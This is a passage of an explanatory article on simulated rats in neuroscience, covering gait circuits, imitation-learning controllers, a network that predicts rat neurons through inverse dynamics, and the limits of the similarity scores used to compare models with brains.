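3. A feedback module uses signals from the joints and paws to adjust the rhythm and trigger reflexes.
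4. A final module converts the rhythm and reflexes into muscle activations.

Bhattasali and colleagues tuned the rhythm circuit by hand so that a rising brainstem signal would shift it from standing to walking, trotting and then bounding. They then froze it and trained the feedback and muscle modules, which have a little over 2,000 parameters, at six speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second. The resulting rat changes gait naturally without imitating recorded animals. Generic networks trained on the same task earned comparable or lower rewards and moved with unnatural postures and gaits.

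Because the units represent cell types, the group could compare its ablations with experiments on mice. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, so left and right legs alternate, while in a bound, left and right legs move together. V0v and V0d cells support alternation, and V3 cells promote synchrony. When biologists removed V0v cells from mice, the animals could no longer trot. When they also removed V0d cells, bounding was the only coordinated gait left.

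In Rat NCAP, silencing V0v and V0d together likewise replaced the trot with a bound at 0.4 metres per second. The group reports no test of silencing V0v alone, so it has reproduced only the combined result. Silencing V3 cells left the trot intact. When the researchers gradually reduced V0v and V0d activity, the trot persisted down to about 35 per cent of normal activity, and a bound had replaced it by about 10 per cent. Biologists could test this prediction by partly weakening the same cells in animals.

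The match with mice is not fully independent, because the rhythm circuit follows an existing model of the mouse spinal cord's gait control and the group tuned it to produce these gaits before any training. The ablations show that the circuit's response survives when it has to move a realistic body through modules that learned separately. At least for the intact circuit's trot, the result does not depend on precise tuning of the connections. Trot remained the dominant gait when the group added substantial random variation to the connection strengths.

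Rat NCAP achieves this correspondence with known cells by doing much less than the 2020 network. It moves over flat ground at a commanded speed, and doesn't forage, aim at orbs or choose what to do. Its gait also differs from a rat's in some details. Its steps are too long at intermediate speeds, and its knees and elbows bend too little as the legs swing forward. The circuit, the simulated muscles or the body could be responsible. Bhattasali and colleagues propose comparing Rat NCAP with networks trained to imitate real rats in the same body, to learn how closely that body can match a rat's movements.

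## How the simulated rat compares with real rats

The 2020 network galloped at a laboratory rat's stride rate, but nothing in its training favoured moving like a rat. In the gaps task, it earned the same reward for an awkward stride as for a natural one if the speed was right. This makes it hard to compare the network with a brain, because if the two bodies move differently, the activity that controls them will probably differ too, even if both systems work in the same way.

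### More natural movement

Researchers have since turned to imitation learning, in which they train a controller to reproduce recorded movements. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that does this for several species, including the rat. In the controller, an encoder compresses the next five time steps of a recorded movement into a short list of numbers, which the group calls a motion intention. A decoder then uses this intention and the body's current state to choose the commands. Once the decoder can turn intentions into rat-like movement, researchers can replace the encoder with a new network that learns a task from reward.

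The group tested three versions of the network on the bowl task. With the decoder frozen, the simulated rat escaped the bowl with the most natural footfalls. When the decoder kept learning, the rat earned the same reward but moved jerkily, probably because the new training overwrote what the decoder had learned from real rats. The third version, which started from random connections, never learned the task.

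That failure does not contradict the 2020 study. Zhang and colleagues had their networks set the turning force at each joint, while the 2020 rat's actuators pulled each joint towards a target angle, which is generally easier to learn. When they switched to target angles, the network with the random start also escaped the bowl, but its gait was unnatural, much like the 2020 rat's.

Imitation alone does not help a simulated rat explore, because a controller that tends to continue its current movement doesn't wander far. This is a problem when rewards are sparse. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) addresses it with a system called SCAMPER, which has two learned sources of movement. The motion prior mostly continues what the body is already doing, and a task network adjusts it to pursue a goal. The behaviour prior switches between activities such as walking and rearing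 in roughly the way real rats do. The task network learns when to use each. In a foraging test with treats placed far from the starting point, only the version with both priors solved the task.

The researchers also trained each system to run at set speeds and compared its gait with measurements from real rats. The table gives the average distance between each system's gait and that of the real rats over 18 measures, in standard deviations of the real data, so lower is better.

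| Controller | Walk | Trot | Gallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAMPER | 0.59 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
| MIMIC-MJX | 1.28 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Trained from scratch | 3.44 | 11.01 | 5.91 |

The bottom row describes a new model, not the 2020 network, though both were trained without imitation. The MIMIC-MJX scores for trotting and galloping mean little, because that controller could not keep up with target speeds above half a metre per second and never developed either gait.

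SCAMPER's trot and gallop are more surprising, since the hour of rat movement used to train it contained neither. The body's physics may favour these gaits once a controller coordinates the limbs in a rat-like way. The body alone cannot explain them, because the model trained from scratch had the same body. SCAMPER's gallop was still nearly two standard deviations from a real rat's. The system also has no vision or hearing, and it moves its joints with direct turning forces instead of muscles.

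### Copying rats instead of setting them tasks

When the first study came out, two neuroscientists not involved in it commented on comparing the network with living rats. Blake Richards of McGill University, who later became a co-author of MIMIC-MJX, thought that a realistic body and set of tasks would make such comparisons far more valuable. Stephen Scott of Queen's University in Canada pointed out that recording from animals during such complicated tasks is very difficult. He wanted the group to try the virtual rodent on simpler laboratory tasks to see where its activity diverged from an animal's.

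Aldarondo and colleagues, with Wayne again among the authors, took another route in their 2024 study, published in *Nature*. They let real rats move freely and trained a new network to copy them. The comparison worked as follows:

1. Record neurons while a rat moves about, and use several cameras to track 23 points on its body. The group collected 607 hours of recordings. Three rats had electrodes in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep region involved in learned movement, and three had them in motor cortex.
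2. Fit the tracked points to the simulated skeleton, to estimate the angle of each joint.
3. Train the 2024 network to move the simulated body along the same path, with more reward for a closer match.
4. Have the trained network imitate the movements made during the neural recordings, and log the activity of its units.
5. Use this activity to predict how many spikes each real neuron fired in every 20-millisecond bin. Then make the same prediction from features of the rat's movement, and see which does better.

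This design avoids the difficulty that Scott raised, because nobody has to teach the rat a complicated task. It also largely removes the problem of unnatural movement, since the network and the animal do nearly the same thing at nearly the same moment. But it guarantees some agreement between the network and the brain. Activity in both accompanies the same movements, so any signal that follows the stride in one will correlate with any that follows it in the other. The important test is therefore whether the network predicts neural activity better than the movement itself does.

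### What the imitating network had to calculate

The group trained the network to act as an inverse dynamics model, a function that gives the joint forces needed to move the body from its present state to a desired one:

forces = *F*(present state, desired next state)

The Harvard Gazette's *Want to make robots more agile?* (2024) gives the example of reaching for a cup of coffee, where the brain works out a path for the arm and then translates it into motor commands. A forward model runs in the opposite direction:

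next state = *G*(present state, forces)

For a single limb segment that swings about one joint, with gravity pulling it down, the inverse calculation is

*τ* = *I*(*ω*\* − *ω*)/Δ*t* + *mgl* sin *θ*

Here *τ* is the turning force, *I* is the segment's resistance to being turned, *ω* is its current angular velocity and *ω*\* is the desired angular velocity after a short time Δ*t*. The last term offsets gravity and depends on the segment's mass *m*, the acceleration due to gravity *g*, the distance *l* from the joint to the centre of mass, and the angle *θ* from the vertical. Two animals can need different forces to make exactly the same movement, because *I* and *m* differ between bodies. Kinematics, meaning the positions and speeds of body parts, does not include these forces.

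A real rat's calculation is much harder than this, since moving one joint disturbs the others and the ground pushes back on the paws. Researchers cannot measure joint forces directly in a freely moving animal. The simulator can estimate them, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how realistic the simulated body is. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) points out that such bodies often have rigid parts and simplified muscles, and that modellers often leave actuator strength as a free parameter because it is hard to measure.

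### How well the network predicted neurons

The network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in both the striatum and motor cortex better than any feature of the rats' movements did. Aldarondo and colleagues say this is consistent with both regions implementing inverse dynamics. They trained the network only to move a simulated rat's body as a real rat does, without using any neural data.

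The inverse dynamics models predicted the neurons' activity better than two other kinds of network that the group trained on the same movements. Some of these were forward models, and others forecast upcoming movement from earlier movement. The comparison tested whether any sufficiently complicated network would have done as well. A neural network transforms its inputs in many ways, and some of the results might match neurons better than raw joint angles do, whatever the network was for.

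The group also changed the masses of the simulated body and trained new networks to produce the same movements with it. After many of these changes, the network's activity predicted the activity of real rats' neurons less well. This is stronger evidence for inverse dynamics than the main result, because the target movements stayed the same while the forces needed to produce them changed. However, it depends on the altered bodies imitating the real rats about equally well. If a simulated rat with a heavier head stumbled more, that alone would make its network predict the neurons less well.

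Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, note that the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, are critical to movement but do not project directly to the spinal cord. The striatum therefore cannot send commands for joint forces straight to the muscles. Its activity might resemble an inverse dynamics model because it contributes to the calculation at an earlier stage, or because it receives a copy of the result from elsewhere.

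A neuron does not fire identically each time an animal repeats a movement, and how much its firing varies depends on what the animal is doing. The 2024 network's latent variables, the compressed description of intended movement that links its encoder to its decoder, also vary. Aldarondo and colleagues also found that this variability predicted how neural variability was structured across behaviours.

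It also made the simulated rat more robust, in a way the group considers consistent with the minimal intervention principle, which holds that a good controller corrects deviations that threaten its goal and leaves harmless ones alone. A walking rat has to correct a paw about to land in the wrong place but can ignore a slight swing of the tail. The match with neurons is suggestive, since the group trained the network to imitate movements and not to reproduce neural noise. Part of the match could still come from the movements, because some behaviours are more variable than others in any rat.

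### A correction to the recordings

*Author Correction* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, August 2025) reported an error in the code that extracted spikes from the recordings. The code's last step had deleted spikes from some cells during short, regular periods. The quality filters then rejected many of these cells, although the group had tracked them well. After fixing the code, the group had the following numbers of putative neurons.

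| Region | Original article | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral striatum | 1,249 | 2,654 |
| Motor cortex | 843 | 1,177 |

The figure comparing predictions now lists 1,788 neurons in the striatum and 1,095 in motor cortex, up from 732 and 769. Aldarondo and colleagues state that all the results still hold, with similar effect sizes. The striatal sample more than doubled without changing the conclusions, which is somewhat reassuring. But the extra neurons belong to the same rats, so the evidence for each region still comes from three animals.

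### Whether better prediction picks out the right mechanism

Aldarondo and colleagues grant that some combination of movement features should predict neural activity as well as their network does. This must be true in principle, because the network's activity is a complicated function of the movement it is copying and the state of its body, and that function could itself be called a movement feature. The result shows that training a network to control a realistic body is a good way to find such a function, which is useful even if the brain produces similar activity by other means.

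It is harder to tell whether the brain uses the same mechanism, and researchers have tested how well prediction scores can show this. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with artificial networks whose design they knew, and tried to identify each one by comparing it with six candidates, including one of the correct design. Linear regression from a candidate's units to the target's usually pointed to the right design, but for several layers it pointed to the wrong one. It matched ResNet18 most closely to CORnet-S, which would have led a neuroscientist to infer recurrent connections that ResNet18 does not have.

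CKA, the score Merel and colleagues used to compare layers with behaviour in the 2020 network, did better. It always ranked the correct design first, although some wrong ones came close. The conditions were favourable, with no noise and the correct design among the candidates. When Han and colleagues left out the exact design and asked only which of two broad families a network belonged to, the scores for the families overlapped in many layers. They also found that an image network called AlexNet predicted recordings from monkey brains about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet trained from a different random start. If a brain and a nearly identical network score about equally well as matches, the score reveals little about mechanism.

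CKA has its own weakness, which Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) demonstrated in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys. In one of the five datasets, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion. For that dataset, the adjusted noise could reach a CKA score close to 1 while carrying less information than the real recordings about which of the two the task required.

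The formula explains how this can happen. Suppose that a brain region's activity consists of two independent patterns, one with four times the variance of the other, and that a model reproduces only the stronger pattern. Its CKA score is

4/√(4² + 1²) ≈ 0.97

even though the model misses a fifth of the variance, and the weaker pattern may be the one that matters for the task. Cloos and colleagues found no fixed threshold for a good score, since the level needed to carry the task information depended on both the measure and the dataset. Even regression with the usual safeguards against overfitting could give a high score without representing the task as the brain did. That warning applies more directly to the 2024 rodent study, whose main result rests on predicting individual neurons.

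*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that more flexible fitting improved predictions of behaviour but made competing models harder to tell apart. The procedure identified the correct model less than 80 per cent of the time. The study did not test neural data, but the problem it raises, that the true model is never among the candidates, also applies to brains. Aldarondo and colleagues find that inverse dynamics matches neural activity more closely than forward models and forecasting do, but a model they did not try may match it more closely still.

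The closest test to the rodent's situation used a simulated fish. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) studied a virtual zebrafish larva that turns and swims in response to moving patterns, using a known circuit of 36 units. They had a language model write and refine programs to predict the circuit's activity. The best program predicted activity more accurately than established forecasting methods when the fish saw the same kinds of pattern as in training. But the accurate programs relied on statistical shortcuts. They did poorly on a new kind of pattern, and the connections they implied did not match those in the circuit. Programs constrained by the circuit's wiring diagram generalised better and recovered the strength and direction of its connections.

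Lueckmann and colleagues also showed that the correct mechanism can score badly. When they used the true circuit without its visual input to predict its own future activity, it did worse than a simple average of past activity. The circuit settled to rest without that input, whereas moving patterns kept it active in the real simulation. A correct model of a rat's motor cortex could score badly for the same reason if researchers left out an input that the cortex depends on, such as touch from the whiskers, which the simulated body lacks.

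These results suggest better tests for the rodent. One would fit the link between network and neurons on some behaviours, such as walking, and then use it to predict neural activity during others, such as grooming. Another would build known wiring into the network, as Bhattasali and colleagues did for the spinal cord, although nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a rat's motor system. The tests with forward models and altered masses already go beyond a single similarity score, because they help identify which features of the network matter. They make inverse dynamics a credible account of what these regions help to compute, but they do not show that rat neurons compute it in the same way as the network.

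None of this evidence concerns the 2020 network, which Aldarondo and colleagues did not compare with any brain. The 2024 network uses a similar body but learned only to copy movements, so its success cannot show whether the 2020 core's reward predictions, or the sequence of activity between the two taps, have counterparts in a rat. According to the Harvard Gazette, a possible next step was to give the virtual rat the autonomy to solve tasks like those of real rats. SCAMPER proposes training models and animals on the same task and comparing them throughout learning, which would come close to the experiment Scott asked for in 2020.
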